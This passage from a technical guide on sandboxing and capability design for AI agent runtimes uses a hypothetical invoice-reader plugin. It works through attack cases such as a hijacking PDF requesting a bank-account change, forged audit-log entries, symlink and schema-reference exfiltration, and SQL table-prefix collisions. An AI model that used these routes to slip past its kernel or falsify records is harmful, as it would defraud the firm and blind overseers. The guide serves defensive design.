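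They also compared overhead, running Sandlock and ordinary Docker on their own computer. They give figures for bubblewrap, Firecracker and gVisor without describing any measurement, so those are best treated as rough. The last row comes from Suneja and Isci.

| Sandbox | Shares the host operating system's kernel? | Start-up | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Yes | About 6 ms | None measurable in a database benchmark; about 35 µs per network exchange that the supervisor checks |
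| bubblewrap or firejail | Yes | About 30 ms | No figure |
| Firecracker microVM | No | About 100 ms | No figure |
| gVisor | Only partly exposed | About 200 ms | No figure |
| Docker | Yes | About 300 ms | About 24% lower throughput in the same benchmark |
| IBM's plugin sandbox | Yes | 344 ms | 30 ms per monitoring cycle, up from 26 ms |

These differences hardly matter for the invoice reader. Even if the runtime started a new sandbox for each of 200 invoices a day, at 300 ms per start, the total delay would be one minute a day. Speed does matter for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, which is the workload Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for.

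Their threat model excludes flaws in the operating system's kernel, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine. An accounting firm that runs strangers' plugins on its clients' books is close to that case. The main drawbacks of a microVM for such a firm are that it must maintain an image and use a host that supports virtualisation.

Sandlock's resource limits are also weaker than those of cgroups. The supervisor adds up the memory a plugin requests, which is enough to contain a buggy plugin, but Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups work better against a plugin that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

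### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist denies everything except what it names. A blocklist permits everything except what it names, so it protects only what its author remembered.

kernex-sandbox, a library for confining agents' subprocesses, is openly a blocklist. On macOS, Kernex blocks writes to system folders and blocks all access to the runtime's own database, `memory.db`, and its configuration file. On Linux it makes most of the disk read-only but gives full access to the user's home directory, `/tmp`, `/run` and several other folders. If the company's ledger were a file in the home directory, the invoice reader could rewrite it. SSH keys and other programs' saved passwords usually live in the home directory too, and `/run` commonly holds the socket files of local services.

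The Linux version may not protect `memory.db`. Landlock has only allow rules, and Salaün explains that within one set of rules, one matching rule anywhere along a file's path is enough to allow access. If a rule grants the whole home directory, a narrower rule for a folder inside it cannot take that access back. According to Kernex's source comments, restrictive rules for the data folder work through Landlock's "intersection semantics", but intersection applies only between separately stacked sets of rules, and each set would still have to avoid granting the parent folder. Kernex's example data folder, `~/.kernex/`, is inside the home directory, so anyone relying on this protection should test it.

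According to Sandlock's README, Landlock rules can only allow access, so Sandlock moves the check to its supervisor when a user wants to block particular listening ports.

Some sandboxes use an allowlist for one kind of access but not for another. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), Codex's macOS profile denies everything by default, then allows reads of every file, limits writes to the project, and blocks network access. That compromise is reasonable for a coding agent but would be a poor one for the invoice reader, because the plugin could read the provider's key and include it in its reply, which goes into the records and the next prompt.

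### When confinement is unavailable

Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13 and has gained functions in many later releases, so the same policy can give weaker protection on an older kernel. Sandlock does not run without version 6 of Landlock's interface, which came with Linux 6.12. An operator can waive individual protections, but only in the policy. During a run, Sandlock also denies any operation that it cannot check safely. According to LocalGPT's documentation, Codex also stops if Landlock is missing.

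LocalGPT continues at one of four levels. "Full" and "standard" start silently, "minimal" blocks only the network and shows a warning, and "none" requires the user's explicit acknowledgement. The "standard" level accepts even version 1 of Landlock, which cannot stop a program from truncating files. On such a system, a confined command running under the runtime's account could empty the log, and the user would have seen no warning. Kernex is more permissive. It falls back silently on Linux systems that lack Landlock, and on platforms other than Linux and macOS it runs the command unconfined with a warning.

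Salaün's documentation recommends the permissive approach of using whatever protections the running system supports. This makes sense for developers who confine their own software. A PDF viewer that drops some of its rights is safer than one that keeps them all, and its users will run it either way. But a runtime can refuse to start a stranger's plugin, so running one with less protection is an avoidable risk. The kernel should define the minimum protection each plugin needs and refuse to start the plugin without it. Ideally, a short probe should confirm that the rules work before the plugin starts.

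### Where the policy comes from

The manifest is the obvious source for a plugin's permissions because it is quick to read and available before the plugin runs. However, the plugin's author wrote it, so the kernel should treat it as a request. Even an honest author may ask for more permissions than the plugin needs out of convenience.

Sandlock can also show which files a plugin changes by running a command, listing the files it would have changed and then discarding the changes. This helps find the temporary folder that an honest author forgot to mention. It reveals little about a malicious plugin, which can behave well during the trial, and it misses any behavior that the test documents don't trigger.

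A third approach analyses the code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brown University prototype that combines code analysis with run-time checks. In the paper's running example, a tool's description says that it writes text to a file but omits that it also sends the length of the text to a metrics service.

An analyser first follows data through the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a short list of the tool's possible effects. In this example, the tool can write files and send data over the network. The synopsis cannot show whether a write will stay inside the user's workspace, because the path is not known until someone calls the tool. The developer therefore replaces ordinary file operations with versions that check a policy supplied with each call. A second analysis confirms that no unchecked operation remains and that the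 tool cannot alter the policy. A trusted client decides whether to allow each call and which policy to send with it.

Adam and colleagues tested this on a real tool server for programmers, using three scenarios. Each had an intended version, which the protection should allow, and a harmful version, which it should block. The first scenario was saving a key in a project's `.env` settings file and editing the user's shell settings. In the harmful version, the model put the `.env` file in the wrong folder. The second was editing proprietary code, and for the harmful version they added the hidden metrics to the server. The third was publishing a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the files included a secret key.

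| Protection | Saving a key | Editing proprietary code | Publishing a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed both versions | Allowed both | Allowed both |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | Blocked both | Allowed both | Allowed both |
| Code analysis alone | Blocked both | Correct | Correct |
| Analysis with checks at run time | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The fixed sandbox failed in the last two scenarios because its policy left the network open. Blocking network access would have stopped both the leaks and the legitimate publishing. Code analysis alone made five of the six decisions correctly, so the run-time checks were needed in only one scenario, where the correct decision depended on a file path.

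Six cases on one server show that the idea can work, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. An "oracle" supplied the right policy for every prompt, so the evaluation did not test the hard task of choosing one. The prototype analyses only Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, in which many tools are written. Their threat model covers careless or confused developers, and the run-time checks are mostly thin wrappers inside the tool's own process.

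Such a synopsis is most useful for checking the manifest of a plugin from an unknown developer. If the manifest requests no network access but the synopsis shows network writes, whoever is installing the plugin should find out why first. The operating system must still restrict the plugin to the access it is granted.

### A policy for the invoice reader

Suppose the invoice reader arrives with this manifest:

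```toml
name = "invoice-reader"
version = "1.0.0"
command = ["python3", "main.py"]
read = ["inbox"]
write = ["scratch"]
env = ["LANG", "OPENAI_API_KEY"]
network = ["api.openai.com:443"]
memory = "512M"
processes = 4
capabilities = ["payable.propose"]
```

The kernel goes through it and decides what each line becomes.

| Manifest line | Decision | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `version` | Accept | Choose the plugin's user account and folders; no access follows from either line |
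| `command` | Accept, with full paths | Read access to Python, the system libraries and the plugin's own code |
| `read` | Narrow | Read access to a folder that holds only the current scan |
| `write` | Accept | One private folder, which also serves as home and temporary directory |
| `env` | Refuse the key | An empty environment plus three harmless variables |
| `network` | Refuse | No network rule, so Sandlock denies connections |
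| `memory`, `processes` | Accept | The same limits |
| `capabilities` | Pass to the kernel | No operating-system rule |

The author asked for the key and the network connection so that the plugin could send smudged scans to a model. Granting them would let the plugin call models directly. Restricting the connection to one provider would not help much, because the plugin could send data out through an attacker's account with that provider. Instead, the plugin can ask for a capability to request model calls through the kernel.

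The `read` line needs narrowing because an inbox may hold every supplier's invoices. The kernel copies the scan of invoice 4812 into an otherwise empty folder and deletes the copy afterwards. The kernel cannot pass the scan as an extra open file because Sandlock closes those before the plugin starts.

In Sandlock's profile format, the result looks like this:

```toml
[program]
exec = "/usr/bin/python3"
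args = ["/opt/plugins/invoice-reader/main.py"]
clean_env = true
env = { LANG = "C.UTF-8", HOME = "/srv/plugins/invoice-reader/scratch", TMPDIR = "/srv/plugins/invoice-reader/scratch" }

[filesystem]
read = ["/usr", "/lib", "/lib64", "/opt/plugins/invoice-reader", "/srv/plugins/invoice-reader/inbox"]
write = ["/srv/plugins/invoice-reader/scratch"]

[limits]
memory = "512M"
processes = 4
```

Neither file list includes the ledger, the log or the runtime's configuration, so the plugin cannot open them. The profile must also be stored outside the scratch folder, or the plugin could loosen its own rules before the next start.

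The profile does not cover everything in the inventory. The runtime should start Sandlock under the plugin's own account, which protects the ledger's permissions and, with suitable file modes, the database server's socket. The scratch folder needs a quota, and a cgroup should back up the memory limit. If Sandlock cannot start on an older machine, the kernel should report the plugin as unavailable and leave it disabled.

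Standard input and output stay open because the plugin needs them to exchange messages with the kernel. The operating system treats those messages as bytes in a pipe, so the kernel has to check `payable.propose` itself when a proposal arrives.

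## Designing the interface between plugin and kernel

Once the sandbox has closed every other route, the invoice reader can affect the ledger only by writing bytes to its standard output, which is a pipe to the kernel. The kernel parses those bytes into a request, identifies the sender and decides whether to act. A mistake in any of these steps can let the plugin act through the kernel, which has all the access that the sandbox took away from the plugin.

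### One request from start to finish

Suppose the kernel has asked the plugin to read invoice 4812 and has given it a task reference, `t-81`. The plugin reads the PDF and sends back a proposal for a new payable. On the wire this is a single line of JSON-RPC, split here for readability:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "payable.propose",
 "params": {"task": "t-81", "supplier": "Nordlicht Papier GmbH",
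            "invoice": "4812", "total": "1240.00",
            "currency": "EUR", "due": "2026-12-31"}}
```

The kernel handles it in eight steps.

1. **Framing.** The kernel reads up to the next newline and treats that as one message. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* specifies the same framing and leaves standard error free for logs. If a line is not JSON, the kernel discards it and logs a warning.
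2. **Size limit.** The kernel counts bytes as they arrive. If it waited for the newline before counting, a plugin that never sent one could fill its memory. kaged kills a plugin whose line exceeds the 4 MiB cap. A proposal takes a few hundred bytes, so 64 KiB is plenty for the invoice reader.
3. **Schema check.** The kernel parses the line once, looks up the method in a fixed list and compares the parameters with its own schema for that method. Extra fields are an error. The total must be a string of digits with a point and two decimals, so `1.240,00` fails. The misread total `1.24` passes, because a schema checks only form.
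4. **Caller identity.** The kernel looks up which plugin it connected to this pipe, and whether `t-81` is one of that plugin's open tasks.
5. **Capability check.** The kernel looks for a live capability that lets this plugin propose a payable for this task.
6. **Rate limit.** The kernel adds the request to the plugin's count and refuses it if the count is too high. Malformed and refused requests count too, or a plugin could keep the kernel busy with them for free.
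7. **Execution.** The kernel stores the proposal for the checks that come before a commit.
8. **Response.** The kernel sends its reply with the same `id`.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"proposal": "p-5520", "status": "received"}}
```

Now suppose the PDF has taken over the plugin, which asks for a change to the supplier's bank account:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "bank_account.propose",
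 "params": {"task": "t-81", "supplier": "Nordlicht Papier GmbH",
            "iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}}
```

This message is well formed and comes from a known plugin with an open task. It fails at step 5:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
 "error": {"code": 1001, "message": "capability_denied"}}
```

The reply should be the same whether or not the supplier exists, so that the plugin cannot use refusals to learn which suppliers exist. The code 1001 is specific to this runtime. The Model Context Protocol recommends that new application codes stay outside the range JSON-RPC reserves, −32768 to −32000. kaged uses −32001 for the same refusal.

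If a check itself breaks, the kernel has to refuse the request. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* requires every component to deny on error, including the rate limiter, which a developer might otherwise let fail open to keep the service running.

Developers can easily promise schema checks and then postpone them. For example, kaged's decision record of 21 May 2026 requires the daemon to validate every payload against the method's schema, but the kaged specification, amended six days later, lists schemas for plugins' own methods as an open question. The first version checks that such a method exists but not what its requests and responses contain.

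### Identity comes from the channel

The kernel created the invoice reader's pipe and started the process at the other end, so it can attribute any message on that pipe to the invoice reader's sandbox without relying on its contents. If the kernel took the sender's name from a field in the message, any plugin could enter `payment-runner` and use the capabilities of `payment-runner`. A secret token would be harder to fake than a name, but anyone who copied it from a debug log would have the same rights as its owner.

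Any program the plugin starts can inherit the pipe and write to it, so the pipe identifies the sandbox a message came from but not the program that sent it. This is harmless as long as everything in the sandbox has the same permissions.

Omi's *Agent Control Plane Invariants*, the rules for the agent runtime in Omi's desktop app, allow request and client identifiers to match replies to requests but not to grant authority. If a tool supplies an `ownerId`, a wrong value gets the request rejected, but a correct one authorizes nothing because the runtime takes the owner from the active request or run. Request numbers can also repeat across plugins. Every kaged plugin counts its requests from 1, so a kernel that tracked pending requests by number alone could confuse one plugin's request 7 with another's. Omi tracks them by client and request together.

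The kernel also shouldn't trust other details that a plugin reports about itself. The Model Context Protocol lets clients and servers state their names and versions, but its base specification recommends against relying on these for security decisions. kaged kills a plugin if the name in its startup message differs from the one in its manifest. This check catches packaging mistakes, but a malicious plugin can pass it by giving the name in its manifest.

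The `task` field in the invoice reader's request is safe for the same reason as Omi's `ownerId`. The kernel looks up `t-81` only among the tasks it has opened on this pipe, so the plugin can choose between its own tasks but cannot reach another plugin's. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) similarly advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authorization each time, because "a handle is a name, not a capability".

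Identifying the caller by its pipe is not enough when several customers share a plugin process, as kaged's projects do. A kaged storage request contains an SQL statement and its parameters but no project, so the daemon can identify the plugin from the pipe but not the project. Adding a project field would not help, because the plugin would fill it in and could enter any project. An accounting firm can solve this by running one process per client, because each pipe then identifies both the plugin and the client.

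### Issuing, narrowing and revoking capabilities

In Zhang's Agent libOS, a capability is an entry in the runtime's own store. The invoice reader's capability for this task could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Resource | New payables in the company's ledger |
| Rights | Propose |
| Effect | Allow (the alternatives are "ask a person" and "deny") |
| Constraints | Task `t-81`; totals up to 10,000 euros |
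| Issuer | The kernel, under the company's policy |
| Holder | The invoice reader |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |
| Uses left | 1 |
| Derived from | The general permission the company approved at installation |

The last row shows how narrowing works. At installation, the company grants the plugin a general permission to propose payables. For each invoice, the kernel derives a smaller capability that covers one task and one proposal. If the PDF for invoice 4812 takes over the plugin, the attacker can make one proposal of limited size rather than unlimited proposals across every invoice that month. Agent libOS treats the capabilities an agent package declares only as information for the package's reviewer.

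A plugin may also need to pass a capability on. For example, the invoice reader may need a separate text-recognition plugin to read a smudged page. It sends the kernel a request to share the page, and the kernel creates an entry for the second plugin with the invoice reader's entry as its parent. Under Zhang's rule, a derived capability cannot be broader than its parent. An explicit "deny" also overrides any "allow".

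Revocation is simple if everything the plugin holds works only through the kernel. The kernel marks a permission and everything derived from it as revoked, and the next request fails. Omi's capability references have meaning only inside its kernel, which rereads the stored permissions before each tool execution. *ADR 0007* (2026), a design record for SharedOS, a platform where whole agent loops are replaceable plugins, withholds the list of permissions from the plugin. The plugin instead gets a broker that forwards its tool calls, and SharedOS closes the broker when the turn ends.

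A capability check can become outdated before the kernel carries out the operation. Suppose a request passes the check at 10:00 and then waits for a manager's approval. The company revokes the plugin's permission at 10:05, and the manager, unaware of the change, approves the request at 10:10. If the kernel relies on the first check, the request goes through. Agent libOS avoids this by checking capabilities again immediately before it carries out the operation.

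Revoking a plugin's access does not erase data the plugin has already read. If the kernel has handed the plugin an open file, it also cannot easily take the file back without ending every process that holds it. Having the plugin request data over a pipe is slower than direct file access, but it lets the kernel revoke access by refusing the next request.

### New skills, child processes and checkpoints

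While it runs, an agent may load a skill, write itself a new tool, start a child process or return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its earlier state). Each of these changes what the model can request, but Zhang's rule is that none of them may, by itself, expand authority over existing resources.

A skill that contains instructions for changing bank accounts therefore brings no permission to change them. A child process gets at most what its parent has. Checkpoints need more care, because they can bring old permissions back. Suppose the runtime saves a checkpoint on Monday, the company revokes the permission to propose payables on Tuesday, and someone starts a new process from the checkpoint on Thursday. A runtime that restored the saved state exactly would undo the revocation. Agent libOS keeps only what is in both sets:

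authority after restoring = authority saved in the checkpoint ∩ authority held now

Agent libOS also drops expired and limited-use permissions when it starts such a copy, since otherwise a one-time approval would become reusable. If the process creates a new object, it may be given access to that object, and the operator can always deliberately grant more permissions. An accepted agent package may also come with a new private workspace and permission to use it.

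Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks covering areas such as files, shell commands, skills, child processes, checkpoints and MCP. Zhang also tested versions with one protection removed and three simple substitutes: tools with no real checks, tools with a confirmation prompt, and fixed categories of allowed tools.

| Version | Tasks completed | Tasks safe | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|---|
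| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the operation | 32 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate memory for each process | 33 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without narrowing for child processes | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Tools with no real checks | 30 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Tools with a confirmation prompt | 31 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
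| Fixed tool categories | 24 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

The full version also refused none of the permitted effects, while the fixed categories refused 15 of 24. With the confirmation prompt, as many tasks were unsafe as with no real checks. Zhang explains that this kind of weakness arises because a check in the wrapper around a tool does not protect the operation underneath.

The three rows with a protection removed are the most informative, but a little disappointing. Removing the narrowing for child processes made only one task unsafe, and removing approval made none unsafe, so the suite tests each protection only lightly. The scripts show that the checks work in the cases Zhang thought of, but they don't search for ways around the checks. The three substitutes are also deliberately weak.

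Zhang also ran 12 trials with a real model on four kinds of synthetic work, some of which included planted instructions, and all 12 were safe. This result is encouraging but covers only one model and a small set of tasks. Agent libOS does not sandbox native code either. An MCP server that it starts as a local program runs under the host's account, so a third-party plugin would still need operating-system confinement.

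### The confused deputy

A kernel can check every capability correctly and still do damage on a plugin's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing data was lost.

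The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use. Hardy considered the obvious fixes. Making the compiler refuse names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to write there. Refusing the billing file by name would have left SYSX's other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a call for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

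The kernel of an agent runtime is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the kernel offers a method, `page.export`, that saves a cleaned-up image of a page at a path the plugin chooses. The invoice reader has the capability for `page.export` and supplies the path of the ledger's database. The sandbox would stop the plugin from writing there itself, but the kernel does the writing and has permission to write to that path.

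Hardy's solution is a capability that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would have to present the right one for each write. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to do this with ordinary file descriptors. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file and passes it the open file, so the compiler never handles the file's name.

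When a plugin communicates over a pipe, the kernel can accept references such as `page-3` and look them up only among the objects it has given that plugin. If the kernel must read a file from the plugin's scratch folder, it should refuse symbolic links. Otherwise the plugin can create a link called `page.png` that points to the runtime's configuration file, and the kernel will give the plugin the provider's key stored there.

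A plugin can hide a network request in a tool's schema. The schema can contain a `$ref`, a pointer to another piece of schema, which can be a web address. If the kernel fetched that address, a plugin without network access could put a supplier's bank details in it and have the kernel send them. The Model Context Protocol forbids fetching such addresses automatically. It also recommends limiting the computation spent on validating a schema, since a malicious one can take a lot of computation to process.

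Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different, although capabilities may look like the same permissions stored by program rather than by file.

### Narrow methods and SQL from strangers

The method `payable.propose` can do only one thing, while a method that runs SQL can do whatever the database allows unless the kernel can analyze each statement well enough to reject the bad ones.

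kaged plans such a method. With `kaged.storage.exec`, a plugin will send SQL for the daemon to run in the daemon's own SQLite database. To keep plugins apart, the daemon is to add a prefix to every table name, so that `presets` becomes `plugin_oh_my_pi_presets` for the plugin `oh-my-pi`. kaged's specification describes the rewriter as "not a full SQL parser" and asks authors to stick to straightforward table names. An honest author will comply. A malicious one will look for a construction the rewriter misses, perhaps a table name deep inside a subquery. Some SQLite statements contain no table name to rewrite, such as `ATTACH DATABASE`, which opens another database file.

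Even if the rewriter works perfectly, the naming rule can let one plugin read another's data. Plugin names may contain hyphens, which become underscores in the table prefix. If a plugin called `invoice` requests a table called `reader_cache`, the daemon turns this into `plugin_invoice_reader_cache`, which is also the full name of the `cache` table belonging to `invoice-reader`. Removing `invoice` would also delete that table, because the planned removal process drops every table with the removed plugin's prefix. kaged did not yet implement the storage method when its specification was last amended, on 27 May 2026, so the design could still be changed.

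The daemon has authority over the whole database, and only a check on names separates one plugin's tables from the rest, so this is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. A safer design gives the invoice reader a private SQLite file in its scratch folder. The plugin can then run any SQL it likes in its own process, and the operating system blocks its access to other files. If the kernel has to hold the data, a cache would need only two methods, one to store a value by key and one to fetch it.

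Zhang reached the same conclusion about Git. Its options and configuration can start other programs or send data to new destinations, so a list of forbidden options is hard to get right. Agent libOS instead offers separate operations for tasks such as inspecting changes or pushing to an existing remote, and none of them accepts arbitrary arguments. It still has to turn off hooks, external comparison tools and other features that could run code, because these operations still run Git itself.

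Narrow methods take more work to build. Each needs its own schema and review, and plugin authors have to wait for methods that do not exist yet. The extra work and delay are reasonable for anything that touches the ledger, but make less sense for a plugin's private files, which the sandbox already keeps separate.

### What MCP supplies and what it leaves to the runtime

A runtime does not have to invent its own message format. MCP covers listing a plugin's tools, calling them and returning results or errors, and many existing tools already use it. In MCP's terms, the plugin is a server, and the runtime is a host that creates one client for each server. In the revision of 28 July 2026, the call that starts the work on invoice 4812 looks like this:

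```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_invoice",
            "arguments": {"task": "t-81", "file": "inbox/4812.pdf"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta` because this revision removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. In MCP, "capabilities" are optional protocol features, not permissions, so the empty list above does not restrict the plugin.

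Each tool has a schema for its input and may have one for its output. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from failures inside a tool, such as an unreadable date. The runtime should pass failures inside a tool to the model, which can often correct the input and try again.

The runtime is responsible for permissions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, the host handles connection permissions, security policy, consent and users' authorization decisions. MCP also requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit call rates, but the kernel cannot rely on these checks because the server is the untrusted plugin. It must also treat a plugin's annotations about its own tools as untrusted. MCP's authorization framework applies only to HTTP, and a local server is supposed to take its credentials from its environment. The runtime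 therefore has to control what that environment contains, and the invoice reader's should contain no credentials.

Agent libOS illustrates the controls a host may need to add. Its operator registers each server and tool in advance, with a fixed start command, time limit and size limit. The runtime pins the tool's schema, checks that the calling process is authorized to use that specific tool, and confirms just before the call that the registration has not changed.

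Under the July revision, only clients send requests, so an MCP server such as the invoice reader cannot send `payable.propose` in the middle of its work. It can answer a call by asking for more input or by finishing and returning structured data. The simplest arrangement is for `read_invoice` to return the supplier, total and due date, and for the kernel to turn them into a proposal under the invoice reader's name. The result then goes through the same size, schema, identity, capability and rate checks as a direct request. A runtime whose plugins need to make several requests during one call can define its own methods, as kaged does, and keep MCP for tools that only take an input and return a result.

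## Keeping the kernel the only writer of records

After the kernel receives proposal `p-5520` for invoice 4812, someone may need to check the records to find out who proposed the payable, who approved it and when. The invoice reader also needs to write things down, which is safe as long as none of its text can be mistaken for a record.

### Diagnostic output, private data and records

A plugin writes diagnostic output, such as "page 2 skewed, retrying", for its maintainers. It also keeps private working data, such as a cache of scanned pages. Neither needs much protection from the plugin. A wrong debug line may waste a developer's afternoon, and the plugin can replace a corrupt cache entry by reading the page again. A false record is worse because other people and the runtime itself act on it.

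*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that rebuilds an agent's entire working state by replaying a log of events. Each event records the actor that produced it and usually the earlier event that caused it. The log also stores every reply from the model, and the runtime uses these stored replies during a replay instead of calling the model again. If a plugin could write to such a log, it could insert a reply of its own, and later replays would treat it as the model's.

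A runtime can handle diagnostic output much less strictly than records. Under kaged's draft logging specification, the daemon deletes operational log entries after seven days by default and keeps at most 10,000 rows. If a write to the log fails, it ignores the error and keeps running. A kernel that handled records this way could pay invoice 4812 and leave no trace of it.

A plugin's private data stays private only if the kernel never relies on it. If the kernel checked the plugin's cache to see whether invoice 4812 had already been entered, the plugin could get the invoice entered twice by deleting one cache entry.

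Some plugins have good reason to change the history the model sees, for example to summarize a long conversation, but they can do this without write access to the records. L3M computes the model's view from the log, and a summary can replace older messages in that view while the originals stay in the log. kaged's planned "compactor" plugins will return a shorter list of messages, and the daemon will then mark the replaced ones as superseded in its own storage. If a plugin drops a message that the daemon requires it to keep, the daemon will reject the list and shorten the history itself.

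### How a debug line can pass for a record

kaged's decision record of May 2026 has the daemon copy whatever a plugin writes to standard error "verbatim into the audit log". Suppose that log contains one JSON object per line, and the invoice reader prints this:

```json
{"time": "2026-12-05T10:07:00Z", "event": "proposal.approved", "proposal": "p-5520", "by": "m.keller"}
```

Keller has approved nothing, but if the kernel records real approvals in the same format, nobody reading the log can tell this line from a real approval. The sandbox does not help, because the kernel wrote the line for the plugin, which never opened the log file.

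The kernel can avoid this by storing the text as a labelled quotation:

```json
{"time": "2026-12-05T10:07:00Z", "event": "plugin.output",
 "plugin": "invoice-reader", "stream": "stderr",
 "text": "{\"event\": \"proposal.approved\", \"proposal\": \"p-5520\", \"by\": \"m.keller\"}"}
```

The kernel fills in every field except `text`, and it takes the plugin's name from the pipe. The JSON encoder puts a backslash before each quotation mark and turns each line break into `\n`, so the plugin's text cannot end its own field or start a new entry. A label without this escaping is too weak, because if the kernel wrote `invoice-reader:` before a message and copied the message unchanged, a line break in it would start an unlabeled line.

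L3M takes the same precaution with the mail that agents send each other. The host stamps each letter with its sender and time. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a letter's stored form cannot contain a line break, so its body cannot be mistaken for a second letter.

kaged's later drafts mostly correct the problem. Each line of standard error becomes a separate entry under the plugin's name, in a table that holds no audit events. After 100 lines in ten seconds, the daemon drops the rest and writes one warning. Notifications, which are messages that a plugin sends without expecting a reply, still go into the audit log, though. The plugin chooses their names, and `payable.approved` would be a valid one. The entry therefore needs a type of its own and the plugin's name as well. The limit on notifications is 100 a second, or 8.64 million a day, which is enough to bury the real events.

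The log viewer also has to preserve the labels. kaged's planned viewer will merge audit events and plugin messages into one timeline, where a hurried user could easily mistake one for the other.

### Recording an action before it starts

In L3M, one component, called the sequencer, is the only writer of an agent's log. Everything else, including a finished tool, a reply from the model and a message from the user, can only post a signal to the sequencer's queue. The sequencer then works in passes:

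1. It empties the queue and records the signals that are consistent with the log so far. A result for a call that nobody made would presumably fail here.
2. It records what the agent's hooks decided about each new event.
3. It works out from the log what should happen next, such as a model call or the end of the turn.
4. It stores the records of those next actions.
5. Only then does it start the actions. They run outside the sequencer, which doesn't wait for them, and their results come back as new signals.

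The order of the last two steps matters most when something crashes. Suppose the runtime is about to pay the 1,240.00 euros for invoice 4812. If it paid first and crashed before writing the record, the log would show an unpaid invoice, and the restarted runtime might pay it again. L3M writes the record first, so the log shows that the payment was due to start, and the restarted runtime at least has a reason to check whether it went through.

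Making a payment and recording its result are separate operations, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a crash can occur between them. After such a crash, the runtime still cannot tell from the log whether the money left. It has to query the bank, or repeat the request with the same payment reference so that the bank can ignore the duplicate.

An agent in L3M cannot bypass the kernel to write to the log, because the token that gives it access to Git never covers any agent's log. The exception is an agent with the broadest permission, `wild`, which includes an unsandboxed shell. L3M also accepts only plugins written in Lean and checks each one as it loads. A runtime that runs third-party Python programs cannot check them this way, so it needs the operating system to block their access to the log file.

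A lock is a weaker alternative because it only stops well-behaved programs from writing at the same time. A hostile plugin with write access to the records can ignore it. In ESAA-Conversational, a tool that lets several coding agents share one history, each writer acquires a lock file, appends its events, checks the result and releases the lock. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) notes that a single-writer queue, a hash chain or a copy held elsewhere would be stronger, and claims only "operational auditability" for the current version. That is enough for developers reviewing what their own tools did, but not for resolving a dispute over a payment.

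### A hash chain for invoice 4812

Even with a single writer, someone who gets hold of the log file could edit it. A hash chain makes many such edits detectable. Each entry's hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from the entry, whatever its length, and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the numbers in the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

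| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice reader proposes a payable for invoice 4812: 1240 euros | 3 × 0 + 4812 + 1240 = 6052 | 70 |
| 2 | Employee 17 approves invoice 4812: 1240 euros | 3 × 70 + 17 + 4812 + 1240 = 6279 | 297 |
| 3 | The kernel commits invoice 4812: 1240 euros | 3 × 297 + 4812 + 1240 = 6943 | 961 |

If an attacker changes the amount in entry 1 to 1420, that entry's hash should be 250, but the log contains 70. If the attacker corrects the hash too, entry 2 no longer fits, because its hash should now be 837 and the log has 297. Correcting entry 2 then breaks entry 3, whose hash should become 587.

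The toy function is easy to cheat, because an amount of 2237 euros in entry 1 would also give 70. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version of such a log. Each line stores its own hash and the previous line's, with "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash on the first line. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

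The weakness is that anyone can do the arithmetic. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can correct all three hashes, and the result is a perfectly valid chain that ends in 587. Several defences exist:

- The kernel can include a secret key in each hash, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genetic designs, allows. An attacker with the file but without the key cannot then recalculate the chain.
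- The kernel can also change the key as it goes and erase the old ones. An attacker who takes over the machine at noon then cannot forge the morning's entries. *VCT* (2026) traces this method to Schneier and Kelsey.
- Someone else can keep a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor has noted 961, a chain that ends in 587 is obviously not the original.

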